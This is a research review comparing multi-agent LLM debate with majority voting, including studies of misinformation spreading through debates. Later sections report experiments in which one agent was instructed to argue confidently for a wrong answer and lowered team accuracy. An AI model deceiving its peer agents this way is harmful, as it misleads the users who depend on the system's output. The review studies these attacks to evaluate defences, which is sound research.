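Many studies compare debate with a single answer from one model. This favours debate, because debate usually ends in a vote, and voting can improve answers even without discussion. A harder test is to compare debate with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers. Even this favours debate slightly, because debating agents also read long messages, which takes computing time and money. A comparison at equal cost counts everything the models read and write, usually in tokens (words or parts of words).

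*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small language models in debates with three agents and three rounds, which produce nine answers per question. Debate raised accuracy over a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. The debating models also had to process a transcript that grew every round, which the vote did not require.

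### Early gains and first doubts

Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate improved on single answers. According to Choi and colleagues, this was one of several early studies that also reported gains over majority voting. But in *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024), Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers, though they tested it mainly on medical questions.

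Some of debate's early advantage over voting may have come from how researchers extracted the answers. A program has to find the final number in each agent's response, and if it misses the number, a correct answer counts as wrong. Choi and colleagues scored Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K with Du and colleagues' extraction method and with their own, for which they told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

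| Extraction method | One answer | Debate, two rounds | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' | 66.2 | 75.3 | 67.0 |
| Fixed format | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |

Debate leads the vote by 8.3 points with the older method and trails it by 5.3 points with the fixed format, so extraction errors can be large enough to reverse the ranking. Du and colleagues used earlier models, so this comparison doesn't show how much of their result came from such errors.

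### Debate against a vote on the blind answers

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them talk. They had five copies of one model answer each question independently, then compared a majority vote on those answers with debates of two, three or five rounds. In one kind of debate every agent read all the others' responses, in another it read only some, and in a third a central agent merged the responses. The seven tests covered arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, everyday knowledge, plausible sentence endings, and judgements about which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

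| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Worst of the nine debate versions | 65.5 | 56.7 |
| Best of the nine debate versions | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote on the blind answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote beat even the best version of debate, although choosing that version after seeing the results favored debate.

With Qwen, however, the vote's whole lead comes from arithmetic and word problems. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the best overall debate version 76%. Across the five other tests, that version led the vote by an average of 1.3 points, winning four and tying one. With Llama, the vote beat the best debate version on six of the seven tests. None of the tests had more than 300 questions, so many of the smaller differences amount to only a few questions.

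Debate and voting scored closer together with larger models. With Qwen2.5 32B, the best debates scored within half a point of the vote on the two tests that Choi and colleagues repeated. With three GPT-4 agents on four tests, every debate scored within about 1.5 points of the vote. In these experiments, the vote provided most or all of the benefit of using several agents.

### Why revising can leave accuracy unchanged

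Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which agents learn from one another only by counting answers. Each agent's belief is like an urn of balls, where each ball is one piece of support for an answer. The agent answers a question by drawing a ball at random. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds a matching ball for each of them and one for its own.

Suppose five identical agents each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each agent is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five blind answers are right. After every agent has added five balls, its expected belief in the right answer is

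$$\frac{6+3}{10+5} = 0.6$$

On average, the belief stays the same as before, though a single debate can raise or lower it. If all five blind answers happen to be right, the belief rises to 11/15, or 0.73, and if only one is, it falls to 7/15, or 0.47.

The same holds for any numbers. Let $S$ be the number of balls in an agent's urn and $p$ the share that support the right answer. If the agent reads $n$ answers, each right with probability $p$, then the expected belief is

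$$\frac{pS + np}{S+n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief as its own. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another. Choi and colleagues conclude that the majority vote accounts for essentially all of the benefit of debate.

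Debate can make a vote less accurate even if the agents' average belief stays constant. Under the example's assumptions, a vote on the five blind answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, all five agents share any shift that the blind answers happened to cause, and a vote on their new answers is right 67.5% of the time.

The theory depends on the assumption that an agent gives every answer the same weight, so a careful calculation counts no more than a guess. If a real model can recognise the better argument, the average belief in the correct answer should rise.

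To test the theory, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents from round to round and describe it as essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy on medicine barely moved over five rounds, starting and ending at 80.2%, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The published series also appear to begin after the first exchange, since Qwen's arithmetic series starts at 54.0% even though it scored 81.4% when answering alone. Debate seems to have made agents worse at arithmetic, which the martingale theory doesn't predict either.

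Choi and colleagues also changed the debate to favour right answers. One version used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. With five rounds and every agent reading all the others, Qwen's average accuracy rose to 82.9%, six points above the vote. A real system has no answer key, and this version also preserves lucky guesses, so it shows only how much a perfect bias towards the truth could add to accuracy.

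Two practical versions used the majority's answer instead of the answer key. In one, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In the other, each agent had a 30% chance of copying the majority. Both raised the average for a two-round debate to about 76.3%, still slightly below the vote's 76.9%. They improved the debate mainly by making it more like a vote, so they are unlikely to help a correct minority.

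### Five debate methods and mixed models

A poor debate design could explain why debate loses to voting. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, therefore tested five published methods, including Du and colleagues' original debate method and Liang and colleagues' version with a judge. They ran each method with four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1) on nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each debate used about six model calls per question.

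The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o mini, in per cent. The last row shows the score of whichever debate method did best on each test.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 65.3 | 58.1 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 71.7 |
| One step-by-step answer | 80.7 | 62.8 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 72.9 |
| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 66.3 | 83.8 | 95.7 | 74.0 |
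| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.7 | 62.8 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 75.4 |
| Best debate method for the test | 80.4 | 62.8 | 81.1 | 94.9 | 75.9 |

Self-consistency beat every debate method on four of these five tests. MATH, a set of competition problems, is the exception.

The results also show that debate's advantage over a single answer depends on how the model is asked for that answer. With GPT-4o mini, the debate methods beat a direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, which agrees with the early studies. But asking one model to reason step by step removed most of that advantage. Each debate method did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test.

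This comparison is somewhat unfair to two of the methods, Du and colleagues' debate and ChatEval, because they did not explicitly ask agents to reason step by step. Both improved when Zhang and colleagues added that request. The published scores also show that, with GPT-4o mini, Du and colleagues' debate did better than a step-by-step answer on both mathematics tests, although the paper reports that it did worse on all nine tests.

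Adding agents or rounds seldom helped. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared each method's answers with the answers GPT-4o mini gave directly. Liang and colleagues' method and two others corrected many wrong answers but overturned many right ones. Du and colleagues' method made fewer new mistakes but corrected fewer wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues then mixed two models, choosing GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random for each response an agent wrote. With Du and colleagues' method, the mixed debates averaged 76.7% accuracy over the nine tests, against 74.3% for debates among copies of GPT-4o mini and 69.9% for copies of Llama. The mixed debates benefited from questions that only one of the two single-model debates had answered correctly.

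Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence that mixing models improves a debate, but not that a mixed debate beats a vote. They did not report results for a vote over independent answers from both models. On the seven tests where they used self-consistency, a majority vote over GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 80.4%, while the mixed debate averaged 80.0%.

Mixed teams may be better than teams of identical agents at correcting a wrong majority. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, they overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for identical agents. Most of these corrections came in the first exchange. But independent voting used the same budget at least as efficiently as debate.

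### Facts and reasoning

Most of these tests measure reasoning, or reasoning and knowledge together, so they provide limited evidence about whether debate stops models from stating falsehoods. Du and colleagues found that debate reduced invented facts, which is more relevant, but they compared debate with a single copy of the model rather than with a vote.

Choi and colleagues label two of their tests factual, but one of them, formal logic, mainly requires reasoning. The other has 272 questions on professional medicine. With Qwen, every version of debate beat the vote on the medical test, by three to six questions. With Llama, the vote beat the best debate by five questions. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate beat the vote by five questions. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they don't show a reliable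 advantage for either method.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence favours voting more clearly. With GPT-4o mini, self-consistency beat all the debate methods on four of their five tests of general knowledge. But some of the questions also require reasoning, and all are multiple choice, so the model only has to pick the true answer from a list, which is easier than writing a paragraph without false claims.

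Choi and colleagues tested one writing task, in which agents summarised 30 news articles. The best agent's score rose only slightly, from 0.269 after one round of debate to 0.283 after three. The score measures how many words the summary shares with a reference summary, so a false sentence that uses some of the same words could raise it.

### What the extra tokens buy

A debate can improve the agents' individual answers without improving the final vote. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,040 of 4,900 questions. On those questions, individual accuracy was 36.9% in the blind round. It rose to 42.2% when the copies reconsidered alone and to 45.9% when they read one another's reasoning.

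Over all 4,900 questions, the blind vote was right 76.22% of the time. After one more round, the vote was right 77.35% of the time, whether the agents had debated or reconsidered alone. The uncertainty in the difference between debate and solo reconsideration was about 0.6 points either way, so a large benefit from this one-round debate is unlikely. The debate used 57% more tokens than solo reconsideration and about ten times as many as a single answer.

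Debate helps on some questions and hurts on others. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average because many gains and losses cancelled out. A system that debated only when it would help could therefore beat both always debating and always voting. The controller tested in the paper used three initial votes to decide whether to debate. It could identify questions where debate would do no harm, but not those where debate would help.

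Reading can also reduce the space left for reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give each agent a window of $W$ tokens for everything it reads and writes. If the question takes $q$ tokens and each message from another agent takes $m$, an agent in a group of $n$ has about

$$W - q - (n-1)m$$

tokens left to work out its answer. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a 200-token question and 300-token messages, each of five debating agents has 600 tokens left. An agent that only votes has 1,800. A debate must therefore provide enough useful information to make up for 1,200 lost tokens of reasoning.

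Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency using five open models on four reasoning tasks, giving both methods the same context window and number of agents. Self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 comparisons, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap was largest with small windows and nearly disappeared with large ones, where an agent could read the other agents' messages and still finish its reasoning.

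This result doesn't settle the comparison at equal budgets, because the ranking can change with the size of the budget and with how researchers define and divide it. Nguyen and colleagues note that Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking when each agent had its own context rather than sharing one. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that, in the same work, debate or aggregation did better at some budgets and self-consistency did better at others.

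### When discussion can rescue a wrong majority

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, propose a model that explains why some discussions correct a wrong majority and others don't. Every agent has a private answer and states a public one, and the other agents see only the public answer. Three rates determine what happens:

- The withholding rate $c$ is the probability that an agent publicly gives the majority's answer when its private answer was different.
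- The internalisation rate $a$ is the probability that an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- The net correction rate $g$ measures how strongly reconsideration favours the truth. It is the rate at which agents that see disagreement move from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they move from right to wrong.

Suppose nearly every agent is wrong and a small share $Z$ privately has the right answer. All of these correct agents see a wrong majority. A fraction $c$ of them give the majority's answer, and a fraction $a$ of those adopt it privately, so the correct minority loses $caZ$. The remaining fraction, $1-c$, state the right answer. Their dissent leads others to reconsider, for a net gain of $(1-c)gZ$. After a round, the correct minority is therefore

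$$Z' = \big[1 - ca + (1-c)g\big]Z$$

It grows if $(1-c)g$ is greater than $ca$. Solving for $c$ gives the critical withholding rate

$$c^* = \frac{g}{g+a}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $g = 0.6$, the threshold is $0.6/1.1$, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the size of the correct minority is multiplied by $1 - 0.15 + 0.42 = 1.27$ each round, and it can eventually win. If they withhold 80% of the time, the multiplier is $1 - 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.72$, and the right answer eventually disappears.

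A blind vote can't correct a wrong majority of this kind, so discussion has an advantage below the threshold. Above the threshold, a group still moves towards the right answer if enough agents start out correct, but otherwise it moves towards the wrong one.

The threshold also shows why getting agents to speak up may not be enough. If $a$ is high, agents that yield in public soon stop disagreeing in private too. If $g$ is zero or negative, reconsideration doesn't favour the truth, so the threshold is zero and even complete openness won't make a small correct minority grow.

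The theories of Choi and colleagues and Mansuri and colleagues differ mainly in whether revision favours the truth. Mansuri and colleagues write the net correction rate as

$$g = \rho(2r-1)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of reconsidering when everyone else disagrees and $r$ is the probability of then reaching the right answer. In their main illustration, $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, which gives the 0.6 used above. If $r$ is ½, $g$ is zero. If agents also never withhold, the multiplier is exactly 1, so the correct minority neither grows nor shrinks on average. This is the same result as the martingale.

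Which assumption is better depends on the task. Agents that can check a proposed answer should be more likely to reach the truth when they reconsider, while agents that only see how many others chose an answer have little reason to favour the right one. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents became more accurate individually as they revised, so revision favoured the truth to some extent. But their final vote was no more accurate than a vote taken after agents reconsidered alone, so individual improvement isn't enough to show that discussion itself helps the group.

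### Testing the threshold

Mansuri and colleagues tested the theory with nine language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and older models such as GPT-4o mini. Five copies of the same model formed a hiring panel and chose between two candidates. The better candidate had more positive findings in total, but no copy could see all the findings.

Every agent read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also had one private finding for the weaker candidate. An ordinary agent had two private findings for the stronger candidate, so it counted four to three in favor of the weaker one and chose wrongly. An informed agent had four, so it counted five to four in favor of the stronger one and chose correctly.

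Each panel had between zero and three informed agents, with 30 tasks for each number, so the blind vote should be right only on the quarter of tasks with three informed agents. In each of three rounds, every agent publicly recommended a candidate and could reveal one private finding. In response to a separate request, each agent also gave an answer that nobody else would see.

Mansuri and colleagues also tested three versions of the instructions. In one, they told agents, "State your honest answer even when it contradicts everyone else." In another, they stressed agreement and warned that contradicting the group would have negative consequences. The third had no added instruction. Withholding rose with the pressure to agree, and discussion improved accuracy less when the withholding rate was further above the threshold.

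Models that reason before answering withheld less often than the others, but they were still above their own thresholds, which their high internalisation rates had lowered, under all three instructions. When Mansuri and colleagues switched off reasoning, or reduced it as far as possible for Gemini 3.8 Flash, both the gain from discussion and net correction rose in all six models they tested. On ordinary questions, though, reasoning often makes each agent more accurate before any discussion starts, so this result doesn't mean it should be switched off there.

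Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own answer. Panels of GPT-4o mini more often shared enough evidence to solve the task, though they used it less well. GPT-4o mini gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did, despite being weaker.

A further experiment controlled the withholding rate, with predictions recorded in advance. When software replaced agents' public answers with the visible majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When it replaced them with the agents' private answers, only GPT-4o mini gained more from discussion. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private, so encouraging honesty would have changed little for them.

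This shows a problem with the term "withholding". Mansuri and colleagues compare an agent's public answer with its private answer from the previous round, so they also count agents whose private answer has since changed. For the reasoning models, the private answer had changed in most of the rounds counted as withholding, and the available evidence supported the majority. An agent that follows the available evidence isn't hiding dissent, even if that evidence points to the wrong candidate.

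The theory's predictions were only partly right on three other tests that split the necessary information among agents. Gains fell as withholding rose above the threshold on HiddenBench, a set of group puzzles, and on MedEInst, a medical diagnosis test. The pattern was unclear on MuSiQue, where net correction was always negative. The theory therefore predicted no recovery from wrong majorities on that test, but discussion still improved accuracy. It also underestimated how often wrong majorities recovered on the other two tests. The theory doesn't account for agents changing their answers because another agent reveals a decisive clue.

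The agents' replies also had space only for a private answer, a public answer and the label of one piece of evidence. An agent couldn't explain why a finding mattered or point out a mistake in another agent's reasoning, so the experiment is a better test of conformity and information sharing than of argument. All the agents were copies of the same model, and their private answers may not reflect any stable belief.

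The tasks favored discussion because a vote can't combine clues that different agents hold, however many times each agent answers. On most standard tests, every agent gets the same question and information, so discussion can only help them use that information better. The large gains here are therefore compatible with Choi and colleagues' results.

### Debates before a less informed judge

There is also evidence that debate can help a judge who knows less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models argue for opposing answers about a text that the judge could not read. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, performance improved when the debaters were more persuasive. The debaters never agree or vote, and the debate succeeds if the judge chooses the right answer more often than without it. The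 result doesn't show that equally informed agents should debate rather than vote.

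## Does debate protect against misinformation?

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question. One has read a false document and always answers wrongly. The other two are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right only when both of these agents are right, which happens $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the time.

The agent that read the false document is never right on its own, but a vote without any discussion is right 64% of the time. If the agents debated first and were also right 64% of the time, the debate would not have improved accuracy. A fair test of debate therefore needs an exposure-matched baseline, which is a vote without debate in which just as many agents have read the false text.

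This baseline depends heavily on how many agents are misled. If none of the three had read the document, the vote would be right 89.6% of the time. If two had read it, the vote would always be wrong, so a debate that was right even occasionally would beat it.

Wang and colleagues mostly compared MADAM-RAG with single models that had read all the false documents. MADAM-RAG outperformed those models, but that doesn't show how well a vote among its agents would have done.

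### The MINT experiment

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. The systems are "benign" in that every agent follows the same instructions and none tries to deceive the others, but some agents have received a false passage.

The passages come from MINT, a dataset the researchers built for the purpose. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a plain false statement for each of 1,142 questions and rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda, for a total of 10,278 passages. The questions come from WinoGrande, from Complex Web Questions (CWQ), whose answers require several facts, and from ETHICS, which asks whether most people would consider an act ethical.

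One question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The correct answer is Cambodia. According to the false statement, travellers confuse the codes because the country with code 856 has a long-standing cultural exchange with Vietnam. That country is Laos, so the statement suggests a wrong answer without naming it.

Becker and colleagues first tested single agents. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. To check that the falsehood caused the drop, they also tried empty filler, a true passage from Wikipedia on another subject, and a false passage written for a different question. These changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except that GLM-4.7-Flash lost 19 points on ETHICS when given irrelevant false passages. The style of the passage made little difference.

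In the debates, three copies of one model spoke in a fixed order for up to five turns. Zero to three of them had the same plain false statement in their prompts throughout. The debates ended by vote or by consensus. In a vote, the agents chose among their final answers after the third turn and kept debating if they tied. Under consensus, the last speaker's answer became the output.

The exposure-matched baseline was a majority vote over three separate answers from the same model, with the false statement in as many prompts as in the debates. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the voting debates were than this baseline.

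| Task | Model | None misled | One misled | Two misled | All misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | Llama 3.3 70B | −2 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| | GLM-4.7-Flash | +2 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | +2 | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| ETHICS | Llama 3.3 70B | +1 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| | GLM-4.7-Flash | −1 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | +2 | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| WinoGrande | Llama 3.3 70B | −2 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
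| | GLM-4.7-Flash | +3 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | +4 | −6 | +12 | +10 |

### One misled agent

With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on ETHICS it was worse for all three models. After the researchers corrected for all 72 comparisons of this kind, counting both ways of ending the debate, only two losses in the "one misled" column remained significant: GPT-OSS's 12 points on ETHICS and Llama's 8 on WinoGrande. The largest gain in that column was one point, so there is no sign that debate protected against misinformation. The debates also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote.

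The vote was hard to beat because one misled agent barely affected it. On ETHICS, the vote's accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points, while the accuracy of the voting debates fell by 10 to 16. The vote's accuracy fell by 25.6 points in the opening example, but that example assumed independent errors. Copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so the two agents without the false statement usually agree and outvote the third. Correlated errors limit a vote's accuracy elsewhere, but they help here. If the two reliable agents in the example were always right or wrong together, the vote would be right 80% of the time instead of 64%.

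The design of the debates may have added to the loss. Every agent after the first received the current draft with an instruction to improve it, so a misled agent that spoke first could influence the other two before they had answered. Kaesberg and colleagues found that independent first drafts improved accuracy in their own debates, and the same change might have helped here.

### A misled majority

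When two or three agents were misled, debate usually beat the vote, by up to 24 points under voting and 29 under consensus. The clearest exception was Llama on WinoGrande, where debate did worse than the vote at every level of exposure.

GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on ETHICS, in per cent, shows how much these gains are worth.

| Method | None misled | One misled | Two misled | All misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
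| Vote without debate | 88.6 | 85.1 | 38.6 | 20.2 |
| Debate, voting | 87.7 | 77.8 | 59.6 | 44.2 |
| Debate, consensus | 87.7 | 70.5 | 62.3 | 48.2 |

When all three agents were misled, debate more than doubled the accuracy of their vote, but accuracy was still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing on these two-option questions. For every model and task, debate among three misled agents was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read the false statement.

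It is also unclear how much of the recovery comes from discussion. When all three agents have the same false statement, none of them has better information to share. Some agents may still answer correctly and persuade the rest, but each agent also gets several more attempts at the question, while the baseline gave each only one. The studies by Shu and by Hao and colleagues showed how many answers change when agents reconsider alone. Having misled agents reconsider without reading one another's messages would separate the effect of discussion from the effect of extra attempts.

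The prompts also differed. The baseline presented the false statement as information beside the question, while the debates put it in the description of the agent's role. The ETHICS instructions asked only for a letter, but debating agents also had to explain themselves whenever they disagreed. Either difference could have made the debaters rely less on the false statement.

### How the false answer spreads

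An agent misled by a false statement could spread its answer by being unusually persuasive, or by disagreeing often, which gives it more chances to persuade. To separate these two explanations, Becker and colleagues measured how often an agent without the false statement adopted another agent's answer after disagreeing with it.

In debates where one agent had read a false statement, that agent and a given peer disagreed in 50% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and task. Two agents that had not read the statement disagreed in 7% to 39%. But the misled agent was usually less likely than other dissenters to persuade its peers. On ETHICS, for example, peers adopted the misled agent's answer by the next turn in 20% to 25% of cases, compared with 48% to 50% for dissenters that had not read the statement. Part of this difference is because those other dissenters were usually right.

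A misled agent can have more influence than another agent by disagreeing more often, even if each of its attempts to persuade is less likely to succeed. For example, a misled agent that disagrees with a peer 70% of the time and wins 25% of those disagreements converts the peer in 17.5% of debates. An agent that disagrees 20% of the time and wins half of its disagreements converts the peer in only 10%.

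Other agents also adopted the misled agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of disagreements) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). The advantage of speaking last is probably smaller than this gap suggests. When the misled agent speaks first, the other two have read its answer by the end of the first turn, so any that still disagree are those it failed to convince. When it speaks last, neither has read its answer at that point.

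The researchers also ran debates in which the misled agent always spoke last. On CWQ, other Llama agents adopted its answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 6% for an ordinary dissenter's answer. This difference mostly disappeared when the researchers randomised the misled agent's place in the speaking order, so the fixed-order debates alone would overstate how persuasive false information is.

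Under consensus, the last speaker also decides the output. On ETHICS, when one agent was misled, consensus debates were 15 to 20 points less accurate than the exposure-matched vote, a much larger loss than under voting. When all three agents were misled, consensus did about as well as voting or better.

Agents that were not given the false statement rarely corrected an agent that had been misled by it. In five-agent debates on WinoGrande, misled agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one in only 10% to 36% of cases. The majority mostly won by outvoting the misled agents, which it could have done without a debate.

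### A one-sentence warning

Becker and colleagues also added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information might be unreliable and telling the agent to check it against its own knowledge. When all three agents were misled, the added sentence raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. It helped less often when only one agent was misled, because the other two usually outvoted the misled one already.

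A warning like this might also make agents ignore true information. When the passage was true, or there was no passage, the warning changed accuracy under voting by between −6 and +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But with only about 100 to 150 questions per test, a real loss of 6 points could easily fail to reach significance. A loss of that size would cancel most of the benefit of true passages on WinoGrande, where giving all three agents a true passage raised accuracy by only 5 to 8 points.

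The warning is still an easy precaution, but its benefit isn't an argument for debate, because the researchers only compared debates with and without it. It might help a plain vote just as much. Its effect also depends on what the model learned in training. An agent can reject a false calling code if it learned the right one, but it has much less to check the passage against when the passage describes a later event.

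A more elaborate safeguard did worse. Before the final vote, a separate agent listed the claims in the discussion that the question itself did not support. Its report changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on ETHICS by 7 to 8 points for Llama and GLM. The researchers suggest that the report came too late because the agents had already stated their solutions.

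### Limits of the MINT results

The debates used only the most effective false statements. Two language models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, had to confirm that a statement supported a wrong answer and, except on WinoGrande, that it contradicted the right one. This left 98 questions from CWQ, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande. On ETHICS, the selected statements lowered single agents' accuracy by 57 to 81 points, while the rejected ones lowered it by 14 to 27. Ordinary misinformation, much of which is vague or only loosely related to the question, would probably do less damage than the statements used in these debates.

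But Llama's passages were also the least harmful the researchers tested. On WinoGrande, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 29 points after reading Llama's false statements and about 50 after reading GLM's or GPT-OSS's. The two biases work in opposite directions, and the study can't show which is larger.

The samples are small, so many of the differences are uncertain by 5 to 10 points either way. Each team consisted of copies of a single model, and the two models that selected the statements were also among the three tested. The results for CWQ and ETHICS are consistent enough across models to support the general pattern, but not to estimate precisely how much debate would help or hurt in another system.

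### Agents that deceive on purpose

The misled agents in these experiments were not told to persuade anyone, but an attacker who controls one agent can make it argue for a wrong answer. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) point out in *When collaboration fails* that the benefits of debate depend on all the agents being honest, an assumption that is rarely questioned. In Wan and colleagues' discussions of news stories, a single dishonest agent could spread a false account to most of the final outputs.

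*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this risk. One of three agents was given a wrong answer to argue for and reminded after every round not to change its mind. This adversary lowered the team's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%, and adding agents or rounds did little to prevent this.

An adversary lowers a team's accuracy even if it persuades nobody, because it casts a wrong vote. The change in accuracy between the first-round and last-round votes is a better measure of persuasion, since the adversary takes part in both. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points over the debate on all four tests. With GPT-4o, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9. This is close to an exposure-matched comparison, and it suggests that discussion did great harm to GPT-3.5's teams and little to GPT-4o's, though all of these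 models are now old.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, asked whether adding a different model makes a team safer. They started with three copies of Llama 3.1 70B solving difficult mathematics problems, then replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b. The replacement was either honest or instructed to defend a plausible wrong answer confidently. The first two columns of figures describe the first revision, and all three columns exclude the deceptive agent.

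| Team | Answers that changed | Changes that ended in a wrong answer | Accuracy after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 42% |
| Two copies and an honest newcomer | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71% |
| Two copies and a deceptive newcomer | 44.2% | 90.0% | 22% |

When the newcomer was deceptive rather than a third copy of Llama, harmful changes rose from 11% of all answers to about 40%, calculated by multiplying the first two columns. Nilayam and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where the deceptive newcomer looks hardly worse than the third Llama. This is misleading because agents changed their answers far more often when the newcomer was there. The honest newcomer also raised harmful changes slightly, to 14.8%, but it helped by increasing the share of answers that agents corrected from 1.3% to 27.3%.

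The choice of measure also affects the practical advice. Nilayam and colleagues call the improvement from an honest newcomer the bonus and the damage from a deceptive one the penalty. A newcomer that might be deceptive is worth adding if the probability that it is deceptive is below

$$q^* = \frac{\text{bonus}}{\text{bonus} + \text{penalty}}$$

For the middle column, the bonus is 53.9 points and the penalty 0.9, so $q^*$ is 98%, which would seem to justify adding almost any model, however suspicious. For final accuracy, the bonus is 29 points and the penalty 20, so $q^*$ falls to 59%. Even 59% is probably too high, because the 71% appears to include the honest newcomer's own answers, and gpt-oss-120b may be better at mathematics than Llama.

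In teams with a deceptive agent, honest agents lost right answers less often when one of them was a different model. With two honest copies of Llama and a deceptive one, at least one honest agent lost a right answer on 30.8% of the problems that both had initially solved. Replacing one of the honest copies with gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6.1%. In teams of GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 9.1% to 5.4%. These figures describe individual agents, so they don't show whether the team would have done better still by voting before any discussion.

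*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an evaluation of recent models, found that the effect of persuasion varied widely between pairs of models, so results from one team of models may not apply to another.

### Debate as a way of checking claims

Debate can also be used for fact-checking, where the system decides whether the evidence supports a claim that may be false. The agents' task from the start is to look for falsehoods, whereas the agents in the MINT experiment received the false statement as ordinary information.

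Automated fact-checkers usually retrieve evidence and then have one model reach a verdict. DebateCV, the system described in *Debating Truth* (2025), replaces that single model with a debate meant to expose and correct individual agents' errors. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a system in which a model extracts passages from each article that support or oppose a health claim. One agent presents the supporting passages, another presents the opposing ones, and a judge extends the debate until one side is convincing enough. *ART* (2026) also uses a supporter, an attacker and a judge, but arranges the arguments as a tournament.

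In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one agent gets its evidence by retrieving documents and the other by searching, and both can gather more during the debate. If they still disagree in the last round, a judge reads the whole exchange and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The judge also receives scores for how faithful and relevant each agent's answers were.

This arrangement should help when one source is false and the other is accurate, because the disagreement leads to another search or a closer look. It offers less protection when both agents find copies of the same false story, because they then agree and the judge never gets involved. High faithfulness scores would not reveal this problem, since an answer can accurately reflect a false page.

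The case for these systems rests partly on general claims about debate. *ART*, for example, cites Du and colleagues and Khan and colleagues as evidence that debate improves factual accuracy. But neither study tested whether debate detects false claims better than a vote among agents that can all read the evidence.

Fact-checking systems also need the exposure-matched test. A suitable baseline would give the same evidence to the same number of agents, have each reach a verdict alone, and count the votes. If a system searches during the debate, the baseline agents should also receive the documents found in later rounds. If debate outperformed that vote, it would be much better evidence that arguing about a claim helps to detect misinformation.

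### Resisting a false dissenter and yielding to a true one

Systems that assign one agent to support a claim and another to oppose it always have one agent arguing for the wrong side. The judge has to reject that agent's arguments and accept the other's. Agents in an ordinary debate face the same problem whenever one of them dissents.

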